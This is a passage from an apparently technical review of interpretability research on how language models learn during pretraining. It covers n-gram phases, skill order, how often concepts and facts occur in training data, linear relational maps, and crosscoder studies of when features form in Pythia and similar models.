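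The unigram and 5-gram terms are log-probabilities, and the last term, similarity, measures how close the word's meaning is to the meanings of the words before it. In the first phase, the unigram and similarity weights rose, while the 5-gram weight stayed at or slightly below zero. In the second phase, the unigram weight fell and the 5-gram weight rose sharply. After that, the weights changed slowly. At the end of the first phase, the three terms together explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. Late in training, they still explained at least half of the variation in the largest models.

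All three architectures went through these phases. From step 80 onwards, the word probabilities of any two of the new models, even with different architectures, correlated at 0.93 or more at the same step. That is good evidence that the sequence doesn't depend on attention. Some of the correlation would be expected anyway, though, because two models that have learned little besides word frequency will make very similar predictions. Training of the Mamba and RWKV models also stopped after about 2 billion tokens, so the comparison across architectures covers only the early phases.

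Michaelov and colleagues suggest that next-word prediction may be the main cause of the sequence. This is plausible because short phrases recur far more often than long ones, so a model has more chances to learn them. It would be hard to design a model that learned 5-grams first, so finding the same sequence across a range of models is less surprising than it may seem.

The models trained on web pages reached the phases in fewer steps than Pythia and, because each step used only a quarter as many tokens, in far fewer tokens. For induction heads, the equation from Aoyama and colleagues predicts the opposite order in steps, with the heads starting to form at about step 780 in the models trained on web pages and about step 400 in Pythia. The phases may follow a different rule from induction heads, or the learning rates and corpora may account for the difference.

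Size had no consistent effect on timing either. Larger Pythia models went through the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger GPT-2 model went through them later than the smaller one. Someone who studied only Pythia could easily have concluded that larger models generally go through the phases earlier.

### Ninety-one tasks in ten models

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* covers a later part of training. It proposes the "implicit curriculum hypothesis", that models acquire skills in a stable order and learn combined skills after their parts. The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital, and 38 combinations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested four OLMo models, Amber, Crystal and several Pythia models on the tasks with few-shot prompts.

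A task counted as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a threshold, 80% in the main comparison. The researchers ranked the tasks in the order each model learned them, then correlated the rankings between models. Across 45 pairs of models, the correlations averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The method section lists nine models, which would make only 36 pairs, but the results table includes a tenth, Pythia 2.8B. Since one set of files for that size was faulty for a time, it would help to know which copy the researchers used.

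Most models first learned to copy and to answer simple questions about who did what, then to change letter case, then to change word endings, and then to do tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. Models from different families could be very similar. OLMo 2 1B had a correlation of 0.92 with Pythia 1.4B but only 0.72 with OLMo 2 13B, so similar size seems to have mattered more here than a shared training recipe.

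These correlations overstate how well the models agree about order, because tasks that a model never learned all share last place. If two models learned the same 50 of the 91 tasks in unrelated orders, and neither learned the other 41, the shared last place alone would give a rank correlation of about 0.82. The real models don't all fail at the same tasks, but their average of 0.81 could still reflect much more agreement about which tasks are too hard to learn than about the order in which the rest are learned. Correlating only the tasks that both models learned would measure their agreement about order.

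The correlations also fell substantially when the researchers counted a task as learned once a model reached a fixed fraction of its own best score. They argue that a weak model can pass such a threshold without being good at the task. That is true, but one would also expect the drop if difficulty accounts for much of the original agreement.

Evidence that combined skills come after their parts is mixed. In 54 of 76 cases, the combination appeared no earlier than either part. In 19 it appeared before one of them, and in 3 before both. All three involved picking out the first letter of a word, so that task may have been harder than intended. Ties, where the combination and a part appear at the same checkpoint, also count as support for the hypothesis, and widely spaced checkpoints produce many of them.

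The sampling is very coarse for early events. The researchers describe a checkpoint roughly every 20 billion tokens, but also about twenty checkpoints in the first trillion tokens, which would average one every 50 billion. At either spacing, previous-token heads, induction heads and most of the shift from unigrams to longer n-grams appear before the first useful checkpoint. The finding that copying is the first skill therefore shows only that models could already copy when the measurements began.

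The study also connects the order to the models' activations. For each task, the researchers averaged activations from prompts that the model answered correctly, similar to the function vectors discussed earlier. They then predicted how accuracy on a combined task would change over training, using only the accuracy curves of tasks with similar activations. The average squared correlation between predicted and actual curves ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across models. Squared correlation measures whether the curves have the same shape, so it can be high even when a prediction is too high or too low throughout. For Pythia 410M, the predicted accuracy was off by 19.5 percentage points on average.

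### Claims that carry over to another run

Trott proposes asking separately whether components in two models do the same job, form at the same time, sit in the same place, connect to other components in the same way, and occupy similar regions of weight space. Two models can match in some of these ways and not others. For previous-token heads, the time of formation and the shape of the curve carry over to other seeds much better than the layer does, and there is no reason to expect the head's number to carry over. No experiment described here compares connections or regions of weight space across the Pythia seeds.

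The general order of learning, especially the move from frequent words to longer phrases, has the best support in other model families. The timing of changes during training carries over only roughly, and only after accounting for the training setup, since batch size, context length and perhaps the learning rate all affect it. It is therefore reasonable to claim that "previous-token heads start to form at around 2 billion tokens in Pythia", but a claim about a particular head or an exact step describes only a single run until someone repeats the finding in another.

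Even with ten seeds, the wide spacing of the released checkpoints makes it hard to measure how much the timing of early events varies. The retrained 160M model that Dahiya and Blondin published has much denser checkpoints up to step 10,000, but it is a single run. A few more seeds with checkpoints saved at the same steps would show the variation.

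## Do features follow how often things occur in the training data?

One kind of data-dependence claim is that a model represents a thing better the more often its training text mentions it. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations down into features) on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. They found that chemical elements mentioned often in text almost always had a feature of their own, while rarely mentioned elements did not. Outsiders couldn't check this result because neither the model's weights nor its training text are public.

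### A threshold that moved with the autoencoder

The three autoencoders had about 1, 4 and 34 million features. To look for a concept, the researchers gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features that responded most strongly to the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether any explanation was specifically about the concept. The researchers compared the results with word frequency for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables).

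A concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of features active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. This threshold was slightly less than one mention per 12 million tokens in the largest autoencoder, where N was about 12 million, and slightly less than one per million in the smallest.

Templeton and colleagues counted these frequencies in a stand-in for the text they had used to train the autoencoders, not in Claude's training text. They searched for each name with a space on either side, which counts the verb "lead" as a mention of the metal and misses "gold" before a comma. They say the autoencoders' training text was very similar to Claude's, so it is unclear which of the two the features depend on.

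Much of the effect seems to come from the autoencoder, because the threshold differed by a factor of about twelve between the smallest and largest autoencoders, although the model was the same. An autoencoder with room for N features will usually reduce its error most by using them for the N most common concepts. If the nth most common concept has a frequency proportional to 1/n, as Zipf's law says of words, the rarest of those N concepts will have a frequency proportional to 1/N. We would therefore expect a threshold like this even if Claude represented rare and common concepts equally well. Claude could also name every London borough, although the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them.

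In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong discussion, a reader similarly argues that autoencoders find the features of whatever dataset they are trained on. The reader's example is an autoencoder trained only on chess data, using a Pythia model fine-tuned on chess. With an open model, researchers could train two autoencoders on the same checkpoint, one of them on text with many extra mentions of rare elements. If only that autoencoder had features for those elements, its training data would explain the difference.

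### Term counts and accuracy in Pythia

The 2023 paper that introduced Pythia includes a study of frequency that takes its counts from the model's own training text. Biderman and colleagues used the deduplicated models and, for each checkpoint they tested, counted occurrences only in the text the model had trained on by then.

One task was arithmetic, with prompts such as "Q: What is 34 times 7? A:". The first number ran from 0 to 99 and the second from 1 to 50. Accuracy for each first number was averaged over the second numbers and compared with how often the first number occurred in the training data. The other task was TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with four worked examples in each prompt. For each question, accuracy was compared with the number of training sequences that contained all the main names in the question and its answer.

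In models with at least 2.8 billion weights, accuracy began to correlate with these counts after step 65,000, or 136 billion tokens. Smaller models showed little or no correlation. Biderman and colleagues call this a phase change, but their multiplication results seem more gradual, because the accuracy gap between the most frequent tenth of the numbers and the least frequent tenth widened over training.

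Models below 1B could hardly do the tasks even with up to sixteen examples, and accuracy can't correlate with anything when a model gets nearly every question wrong. Both tasks also give credit only for fully correct answers, which can make steady improvement look sudden. Frequency may therefore have begun to matter before the correlation appeared, when the larger models were still too inaccurate to show it. Checking the probability of the right answer at earlier checkpoints would help test this.

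The arithmetic result is also weak because small numbers are usually both more common in text and easier to multiply. The 2.8B deduplicated model, the smallest to show the effect, may have been trained on the standard Pile, in which case the counts for that model came from the wrong text.

This study shows which questions the models answer correctly, but not how they represent the names or numbers in those questions.

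### Counting one pair by hand

Suppose we want to know how often a Pythia model had met "Norway" and "Oslo" together by step 65,000. An index of the whole Pile might report 10,000 sequences containing both names, and an index of the deduplicated Pile 6,000. (Both figures are invented.)

Neither is the answer. At step 65,000 a model has trained on 136 billion tokens, which is 41% of the standard Pile's 334 billion and 66% of the deduplicated Pile's 207 billion. If the pair is spread evenly, the counts are:

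| Step | Standard model | Deduplicated model |
|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 10,000 × 0.41 ≈ 4,100 | 6,000 × 0.66 ≈ 4,000 |
| 120,000 | 10,000 × 0.75 ≈ 7,500 | 6,000 × 1.22 ≈ 7,300 |
| 143,000 (end) | 10,000 × 0.90 ≈ 9,000 | 6,000 × 1.45 ≈ 8,700 |

The standard model's count never reaches 10,000 because training stops before the end of the Pile, while the deduplicated model's count passes 6,000 because training starts a second pass through its corpus. The deduplicated model's final count of 8,700 includes only 6,000 different sequences, about 2,700 of which were used twice. A researcher who thinks that repeated text teaches a model less than new text should report both the total count and the number of different sequences.

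It is reasonable to assume that a common pair is spread evenly through the data, but if a pair occurs only a dozen times, most of those occurrences could fall after the checkpoint or in the part of the Pile that the model is never trained on. Biderman and colleagues urge people to count occurrences in the training batches instead. For step 65,000, that means searching the first 65,000 batches and recording each sequence that contains both names, in every form the tokenizer gives them (with and without a leading space, for instance).

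Even an exact count of co-occurrences doesn't measure how often the training data states a fact. "She left Norway after two winters in Oslo" contains both names but doesn't mention a capital, while "the Norwegian capital, Oslo" states the fact without the word "Norway". A sequence can also run from one document into the next, with "Norway" in a recipe and "Oslo" in an unrelated court report. Longer sequences contain more of these accidental pairs, so counts are hard to compare between models with different sequence lengths.

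Oslo is Norway's largest city as well as its capital, so a single count can't separate the two facts. To estimate how often the text says that Oslo is the capital, we could read a random sample of the matches. If 30 out of 100 said so, then about 1,200 of the 4,100 matches in the standard model's training data up to step 65,000 would state that fact.

### A linear map from country to capital

The main study of frequency and internal representations is *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025). It examined facts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as Norway, "has the capital" and Oslo, and tested whether the model's mapping from subject to object is close to linear.

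In the prompt "The capital of Norway is", let s be the activations at "Norway" in a middle layer, and let o be the activations at the last position in the final layer, from which the model predicts "Oslo". The model computes o from s through many layers that are not linear. A linear relational map replaces all of them with

o ≈ β × W × s + b

W is a grid of numbers, b is a list of numbers, and β is a single scaling factor. If s and o were single numbers instead of long lists, this would be a straight line with slope βW and intercept b.

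The slope comes from the model itself. For each of eight example countries, researchers work out how much every number in o changes when any number in s changes slightly. This gives a grid J (the Jacobian), and then

W = average of J over the eight examples

b = average of (o − J × s) over the eight examples

The slope found this way is usually too shallow, so they multiply it by a β chosen for each relation. The same W, b and β must then work for every other country.

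Two scores measure how well the maps work. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the map and the full model predict the same token. Causality is the share of attempts in which researchers can use the map to change the model's answer as intended. To turn "Oslo" into "Paris", they run W backwards to find the change in s that should produce the activations for "Paris", make that change at "Norway", and let the model continue. Merullo and colleagues mostly use causality, because early checkpoints often give the same answer to everything, and a map can easily score high on faithfulness by copying that answer.

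### Thresholds in OLMo and GPT-J

They fitted these maps for 24 relations in three models: the revised OLMo 7B and 1B from 2024, and GPT-J, an older 6-billion-weight model trained on the Pile. They tested eight checkpoints of each OLMo model, with labels ranging from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens.

The researchers' counting tool records each appearance of about 10,000 names in the OLMo training batches. Two names co-occur if they appear in the same training sequence. Searching about 2 trillion tokens took roughly a day on 900 processors. The researchers couldn't reconstruct GPT-J's batches, so they used What's In My Big Data to count co-occurrences within documents across the whole Pile. On the final OLMo checkpoint, the two methods agreed closely, with document counts slightly higher because a document can be longer than a training sequence.

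Across relations, causality had a correlation of 0.82 with average co-occurrence, 0.66 with the frequency of the subject alone, and 0.59 with the frequency of the object alone. The association with co-occurrence is strong, but the ranking of the three correlations is less certain because there are only 24 relations. At a single checkpoint, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.62 to 0.92 for a correlation of 0.82, and about 0.35 to 0.84 for a correlation of 0.66. Testing the same relations at eight checkpoints adds far less information than testing new relations.

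Merullo and colleagues also report a threshold for each model. Above it, causality averaged more than 0.9, which they count as nearly perfectly linear.

| Model | Where the counts come from | Average co-occurrences per pair |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | Training batches | About 1,000 |
| GPT-J 6B | Documents in the whole Pile | About 2,000 |
| OLMo 1B | Training batches | About 4,000 |

The thresholds held whether a relation reached them early or late in training. This matters because counts rise while everything else about the model improves, which makes the two effects hard to separate. A pair that occurs once every 41 million tokens reaches 1,000 occurrences at the first checkpoint tested, while one that occurs once every 838 million tokens needs about twenty times as much training. If both relations are linear by the time they reach 1,000, the count predicts linearity better than the amount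 of training does.

The count at which a relation becomes linear is known only to within a factor of two or so, because a pair's count rises about two and a half times from 41 to 104 billion tokens and then doubles between each of the next few checkpoints. A relation that is already linear at 41 billion tokens could have become linear at a much lower count. OLMo 7B has public checkpoints from 4 billion tokens onwards, which would narrow the estimates.

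Each threshold is also an average over a whole relation. If one pair occurs 9,100 times and nine others occur 100 times each, the average is 1,000, even though nine of the ten pairs occur far less often. Linear maps also sometimes formed below the threshold. The smaller OLMo model needed more examples than the larger one, which is consistent with an effect of model size, but Merullo and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about size from three models.

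(The last 7B checkpoint is hard to identify. A footnote gives step 409,000, which is 1.7 trillion tokens rather than 2 trillion, while a figure caption gives 550,000 steps, or 2.3 trillion, more than that model's whole pretraining run. This affects the final counts but not the comparison between relations.)

Accuracy and linearity don't always match. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the linear map's causality was only 44%. Stars and their constellations co-occurred about 21 times on average in the whole training text, so the model can learn facts that seldom appear there, in some way that the linear map doesn't capture. An early checkpoint showed the opposite gap, with a causality of 65% for a food's country of origin when its accuracy was still 42%.

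For eight commonsense relations, such as the outside colour of a fruit, the correlation with co-occurrence fell to 0.42. One likely reason is that co-occurrence is a poor measure of how often text expresses such knowledge. People can write about historians at length without putting "historian" near the phrase "researching history".

### Predicting counts in another model's data

If linearity depends on frequency, it should be possible to estimate from a model how often things occur in its training text. Merullo and colleagues trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are averaged) to predict these counts from the quality of the maps, the model's accuracy and the log-probability of the right answer. They fitted it on one model and tested it on the other, adjusting for the difference in training length. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within a factor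 of ten of the true count.

| Prediction | With map scores | Without map scores | Always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object count, OLMo to GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Object count, GPT-J to OLMo | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Co-occurrence, OLMo to GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Co-occurrence, GPT-J to OLMo | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The first row is a success because the forest had no counts from the Pile. The other rows are less impressive, with reported uncertainties of 7 to 17 percentage points. Co-occurrence counts cluster so tightly that always guessing the average is nearly as accurate as the forest, even though co-occurrence had the strongest correlation with causality.

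Individual predictions were sometimes far off. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times in the Pile by the paper's count. The forest predicted 5,826 occurrences from the fact that Prince William is her son, and 131 from the same fact about Prince Harry. For the constellation Boötes, it predicted 974,550 occurrences, while the actual count was 2,817. The method might give a rough idea of whether a model with secret training data had seen a lot of text about a subject, but it can't yet give reliable counts.

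### Weaker correlations in Olmo 3

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found a weaker form of the same association in a follow-up on a newer model, Olmo 3 7B. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, they fitted linear maps for 28 relations. Faithfulness ranged from 87.5% for a country's capital to 7.5% for a person's father.

| Count | 2025 study: OLMo, causality | 2026 study: Olmo 3 7B, faithfulness |
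|---|---|---|
| Subject and object together | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Subject | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Object | 0.59 | 0.57 |

We can't compare the columns directly because the later study used a different score (rank correlation), a somewhat different set of relations, and document counts from all three of Olmo 3's training mixes combined. An association still exists in the newer model, but co-occurrence is no longer clearly the best predictor.

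Rohweder and colleagues predicted faithfulness better without using the relation or the corpus. They prompted the model with "Norway is known for" and measured how strongly its activations at "Norway" pointed towards the answer it would later give about, say, the capital. Across relations, this score correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. They conclude that linearity depends mostly on what the model already retrieves about the subject. This is compatible with a frequency effect, because people often mention a country together with the things it is known for. But if they are right, a well-known fact might be linear despite few mentions, and a common but incidental pairing might not be.

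They also found that some relations score well or badly for reasons unrelated to knowledge. The maps predict only the first token of an answer. When the model was asked where 91 people studied, its answer began with "University" for 54 of them, so a map could score well by always predicting that token. A map from names to genders has only two possible answers.

Some names are ambiguous. For the actor Barry Sobel, the model's activations pointed towards "Jewish" and "Israel", apparently because of the rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star "rho01 Cnc", they pointed towards machining, where CNC stands for computer numerical control. An accurate count of the actor's name wouldn't help, because the model seems to represent someone else.

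### Other counts that do and don't predict learning

Frequency also predicts which facts a model learns in further training. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued to train several models, including an OLMo model, on updated information. How often a name occurred in pretraining was the strongest predictor of whether a model learned the new facts about it. The models briefly learned facts about frequent names before getting worse at them again, and they hardly learned facts about rare names.

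*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) found no correlation, across 1,270 measures, between when a model acquired a concept and how often the concept's name occurred in the training data. Models were late to acquire "active voice", for example, although its vocabulary is common. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the previous one. A text about Oslo usually contains the word "Oslo", but almost every text contains sentences in the active voice and very few use the term. The frequency of a name is therefore a sensible measure of how often a concept occurs only if people have to name the concept to discuss it.

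### Does frequency make representations linear?

Merullo and colleagues suggest that developers could improve a model by making sure that important facts are mentioned often enough to pass the threshold. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) gives a reason to do this. It fine-tuned eleven models on new relations, made by randomly relabelling the answers of existing ones. The more linear the original relation was, the better the model extended the new one to further subjects, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92. But adding mentions will help only if frequency causes linearity, which Merullo and colleagues say they can't show because training comparison models would have cost too much.

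Frequent facts also differ from rare ones in how their names are tokenised. Countries and capitals tend to have short names, often a single token. A star called "rho01 Cnc" is split into several tokens, and the map has to start from the activations at the last one. Relations whose subjects have long or awkward names might therefore have poor maps at any frequency. Rohweder and colleagues ruled out one simple alternative explanation in Olmo 3, where the model's general tendency to produce an answer's first token didn't predict faithfulness (a correlation of −0.11). The effects of the subjects' length and tokenisation remain untested.

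Comparing pairs within one relation would remove many of these differences. For example, one could compare common and rare country names with the same number of tokens and see whether the map still works better for the common ones. This test would need a relation with many pairs, and the dataset has only 24 countries with capitals.

Variety of wording is harder to separate from frequency. A pair that occurs 4,000 times has probably appeared in news reports, timetables, novels and encyclopaedia entries, so the model has had to connect the two names in many contexts. But a thousand copies of one template would give a pair the same count as a thousand different sentences. If variety is what makes a representation linear, repeating one sentence until the pair passed the threshold would do little to make its representation linear.

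Pythia allows a partial test of whether the number of mentions or their variety matters most, because deduplication removes mostly copies. Some relations must have lost many more co-occurrences than others when EleutherAI deduplicated the Pile. Those relations should have worse maps in the deduplicated models than in the standard ones if number matters most, and about equally good maps if variety does. The comparison should use checkpoints from before the deduplicated models start their second pass and leave out the 2.8B pair.

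Changing the counts and retraining the model would be more conclusive. Wei and colleagues did this for grammar in 2021, according to the summary in *Natural Ungrokking* (2026). They varied how much evidence of subject-verb agreement the training text contained, and the model's use of the rule followed both the absolute and the relative frequency, which is causal evidence about behaviour. For linear maps, the same experiment would add mentions of some randomly chosen pairs, in varied wording, and leave similar pairs unchanged.

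## When do features appear, and do they last?

In the frequency studies, researchers chose facts and then looked for them in the model. A sparse autoencoder instead produces its own list of features from a layer's activations, so running one at every checkpoint should show when each feature appears. But two autoencoders seldom produce the same list, even from the same activations.

For the activations x at one position, the autoencoder gives each feature i a value fᵢ, which is zero for most inputs, and a direction dᵢ of length 1. It rebuilds x as x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ × dᵢ, where b is a constant, and its training minimises

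loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ fᵢ

The first term of the autoencoder's loss measures the error in the rebuilt activations. The second, an L1 penalty, pushes the autoencoder to use few features at a time. Many different lists of features do almost equally well on this loss, and the autoencoder's random seed affects which one it learns. Suppose the autoencoder for step 5,000 has a feature for plural nouns, while the one for step 6,000 has separate features for plural people and plural things. The model may have learned the distinction between those steps, or the second autoencoder may have divided the same activations differently. In either case, a researcher comparing the lists would record that one feature disappeared and two appeared.

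### One list for every checkpoint

A crosscoder avoids this matching problem by learning one list for all the checkpoints together. Researchers run the same text through each checkpoint t, which gives activations x_t, and the crosscoder combines them into a single value fᵢ for each feature. Each checkpoint has its own direction dᵢ,t for that feature:

x̂_t = b_t + Σᵢ fᵢ × dᵢ,t

loss = Σ_t ‖x_t − x̂_t‖² + λ × Σ_t Σᵢ Ω(fᵢ × ‖dᵢ,t‖)

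In the simplest version, Ω leaves the number in brackets unchanged, which again gives an L1 penalty. The directions can now have any length, and the length ‖dᵢ,t‖ is the feature's strength at checkpoint t. If a feature doesn't help rebuild the activations at step 128, its direction there adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so training shrinks that direction towards zero. If a plural-noun feature's direction has a length of 0.02 at step 512, 0.4 at step 1,000 and 0.9 at step 5,000, the feature appeared at around step 1,000.

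Doubling all of a feature's lengths and halving fᵢ would leave the loss unchanged, so the lengths can show how one feature developed but not whether it is stronger than another.

### When features form in Pythia

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied crosscoders to layer 6 of Pythia-160M and layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B, the middle of each model. The crosscoders had up to 98,304 features for the small model and 32,768 for the large one. They were trained on 32 of the 154 checkpoints: all 20 before step 10,000 and 12 later ones.

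The features showed two main patterns. Initialisation features exist in the random starting weights, dip and recover at around step 128, and then slowly fade. Emergent features mostly begin to form at around step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens). Some form abruptly and others gradually, and they reach full strength at very different times. Since the neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 512 and 2,000, the starting point could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 4.2 billion tokens. Emergent features also started to rise at around step 1,000 in two 160M runs with other seeds and in a GPT-2 model.

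Most emergent features were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. A feature that forms at step 1,000 and survives to the end is present at 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66%, so most of these features last nearly as long as they could. This percentage is less useful for features that form late, because most of the checkpoints come from the first 7% of training. A feature that exists only from step 1,000 to step 9,000 is present at 28% of the checkpoints, while one that exists from step 47,000 to the end is present at 25%, even though it lasts twelve times as long.

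Ge and colleagues also report that most features turn sharply at around step 1,000, so that their directions before and after are nearly perpendicular. We would expect this result even if nothing had turned, because they measured emergent features, which hardly existed before then, and the direction of a feature with almost no strength is mostly noise. The slower rotation afterwards is more informative. At the end of training, the features' directions are still noticeably similar to those they had soon after step 1,000.

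Features that peak later tend to be more complex, but the relationship is weak. Claude Sonnet 4 rated 100 emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a rich theme found in varied contexts). The ratings correlated with the time of the peak at 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. In the 6.9B model, features that respond to the previous token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features arose mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

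The second range is surprisingly late, because Pythia's induction heads form by about step 3,000. The crosscoder may be partly responsible. In the 160M model, Ge and colleagues found three features for long stretches of repeated text, each of which existed only during a different part of training. When they varied the crosscoder's size from 6,144 to 98,304 features, larger crosscoders had more of these features, but almost exactly one was active at each checkpoint after step 2,000. The model seems to have represented one thing throughout, which the larger crosscoders split into several features that existed at different times. Ge and colleagues say that this is rare and mostly affects features that are active often.

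### Word statistics before features?

Ge and colleagues suggest that a model first learns word statistics and only then begins to form features. To test the first half, they compared the model's predictions P with the true token frequencies Q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P × log(P/Q)

This divergence is zero when the two match. They did the same for bigrams. Both divergences fell quickly early in training, while the loss came close to the lowest value a model could reach with those statistics alone. This agrees with the n-gram results of Michaelov and colleagues.

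For the second half, they measured how much of the activation space each feature has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (d̂ᵢ · dⱼ)²

Here d̂ᵢ is dᵢ scaled to length 1. A feature perpendicular to all the others scores 1, and two identical features score 0.5 each. The total over all features fell and then rose around the turning point, eventually reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in the 160M model. Ge and colleagues interpret this as the model compressing its initialisation features to make room for new ones. The total also depends on the size of the list, which they say is probably why it was lower for the 6.9B model.

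The timing supports a change of emphasis, but some grammatical information is present before most of the features form. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the last-layer activations of Pythia-6.9B to tell whether a sentence has a singular or plural subject. By step 512, the probes were nearly perfect, even on nouns they had not been trained on, while the model's choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance. The crosscoder covers a different layer, and step 512 is only one checkpoint before step 1,000, so the disagreement about timing may be small. A probe can also detect a direction too faint to appear as a crosscoder feature.

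### Do the features affect performance?

Ge and colleagues tested whether the features matter for subject-verb agreement, copying repeated tokens and the John and Mary task. They estimated each feature's effect from how steeply the score changes with the feature, much as the earlier circuit searches did for connections. They then ranked the features by average effect across checkpoints and removed either the top features or all the others.

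In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", the features for plural nouns formed before the features that mark the phrase "near the desk" or its end. Three features for such phrases each had the largest effect at a different time in training. The model may have changed how it does the task, or the crosscoder may have split one feature in two, since two of the three respond to the end of the phrase.

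Removing a few dozen features was usually enough to disrupt performance, and keeping only a few dozen was usually enough to recover it. Random features had far less effect in the comparison Ge and colleagues ran. In the John and Mary task, however, removing the top features greatly reduced performance, but keeping only those features did not restore it. The tests are good evidence that the model uses these features at the checkpoints tested, but not that the ability developed because the features formed.

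### Scoring a feature's part in grammar

A feature can stay strong while the model stops using it for a task. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore track each feature's effect on grammar as well as its strength. They score each prompt by

m = log-probability of the wrong word − log-probability of the right word

and define a feature's indirect effect (IE) as m with the feature set to zero, minus m without any change. A positive IE means that the feature helps the model to choose the right word. They estimate IE from slopes, as Ge and colleagues do, and compare checkpoints with a relative score:

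RelIE at checkpoint c = |IE at c| / sum of |IE| over the checkpoints compared

If a feature's IE is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 at three checkpoints, its RelIE scores are also 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The scores would be the same if the effects were a hundred times smaller, so Bayazit and colleagues first select features with large effects. The formula also ignores signs. A feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another gets the same score at both, so it looks like a shared part of the model's grammar.

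Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layers of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and BLOOM 1B, an open multilingual model. They chose checkpoints where grammatical accuracy or the activations changed a lot. The Pythia checkpoints are labelled 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, which fits steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000 if each step is rounded to 2 million tokens, so the last is the end of training.

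Pythia's agreement accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% between the first and third of these checkpoints. The table shows some features from a crosscoder trained on the last three checkpoints.

| What the feature responds to | RelIE at step 512 | At step 2,000 | At step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
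| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for particular words and word pieces generally appear before features for grammatical classes. Many of the most important features at step 2,000 are still important at step 143,000, but others matter at only one of these steps, even though accuracy hardly changes between them. In OLMo, more abstract features, such as one for plural nouns that name jobs, were still emerging late in its 3 trillion tokens of training. BLOOM began with separate features for some languages and later developed more that worked across several. By the end of training, its agreement features overlapped most among languages written in the Latin alphabet, and less for Arabic and Hindi.

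People judged what each feature responds to, and did so only for the top ten per checkpoint, so the trend is partly a matter of interpretation. The early scores may also miss features that the model already had. He et al. found that Pythia 1B's activations contain information about subject number before its output table (the weights that turn final activations into token scores) can express it. At step 512, a feature with that information would have almost no effect on the answer, so its RelIE would make it appear to have formed later.

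### An earlier method

Before these crosscoders, *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proposed SAE-Track, which initializes each checkpoint's autoencoder with the trained autoencoder from the previous checkpoint. Since activations change little between nearby checkpoints, most features keep the same index from one autoencoder to the next, and each autoencoder after the first needs less than a twentieth of the usual training. The main results are from layer 4 of the deduplicated Pythia-410M.

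Features for single tokens existed from the start, while those for concepts, such as user authentication in computer code, took shape gradually. To measure this, Xu and colleagues took the 25 positions in text where a finished feature was most active and traced their activations back through training:

progress = average similarity among the 25 − average similarity among random positions

This score rose smoothly for most features. Features kept changing direction after their meaning had settled, and became fully stable only late in training.

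The feature at a given place in the list may change because the model changed, or because the autoencoder replaced one feature with another. The progress score is less vulnerable to this ambiguity because it uses an autoencoder only to choose the 25 positions. But it starts from features that exist at the end, so it can't detect any that disappeared.

### Do the studies agree?

The three studies did not all test the same Pythia model, so their dates can't be checked against each other exactly. The study by He and colleagues overlaps most with the other two. It fitted crosscoders to the output tables of three Pythia sizes, two of which Ge and colleagues also used and one of which Bayazit and colleagues used.

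| Study | Pythia models | Checkpoints | When things change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | 160M, 6.9B | 32 | Most features start to form around step 1,000 |
| Bayazit and colleagues | 1B | Two or three at a time | Important features change between steps 512 and 2,000, and again by the end |
| Xu and colleagues | 410M, deduplicated | Numbered 0 to 153 | Concepts form gradually, with examples at steps 5,000 to 11,000 |
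| He and colleagues | 160M, 1B, 6.9B | 32 | Output table reorganises between steps 512 and 1,600 |

Steps 512 to 2,000 are an important period in three of the four. (He and colleagues end their window at step 1,600, but there is no checkpoint there, so 2,000 is safer.) The agreement is only rough, because just one checkpoint falls strictly inside that period. The learning-rate warm-up that all the sizes share also ends during the period, at step 1,430.

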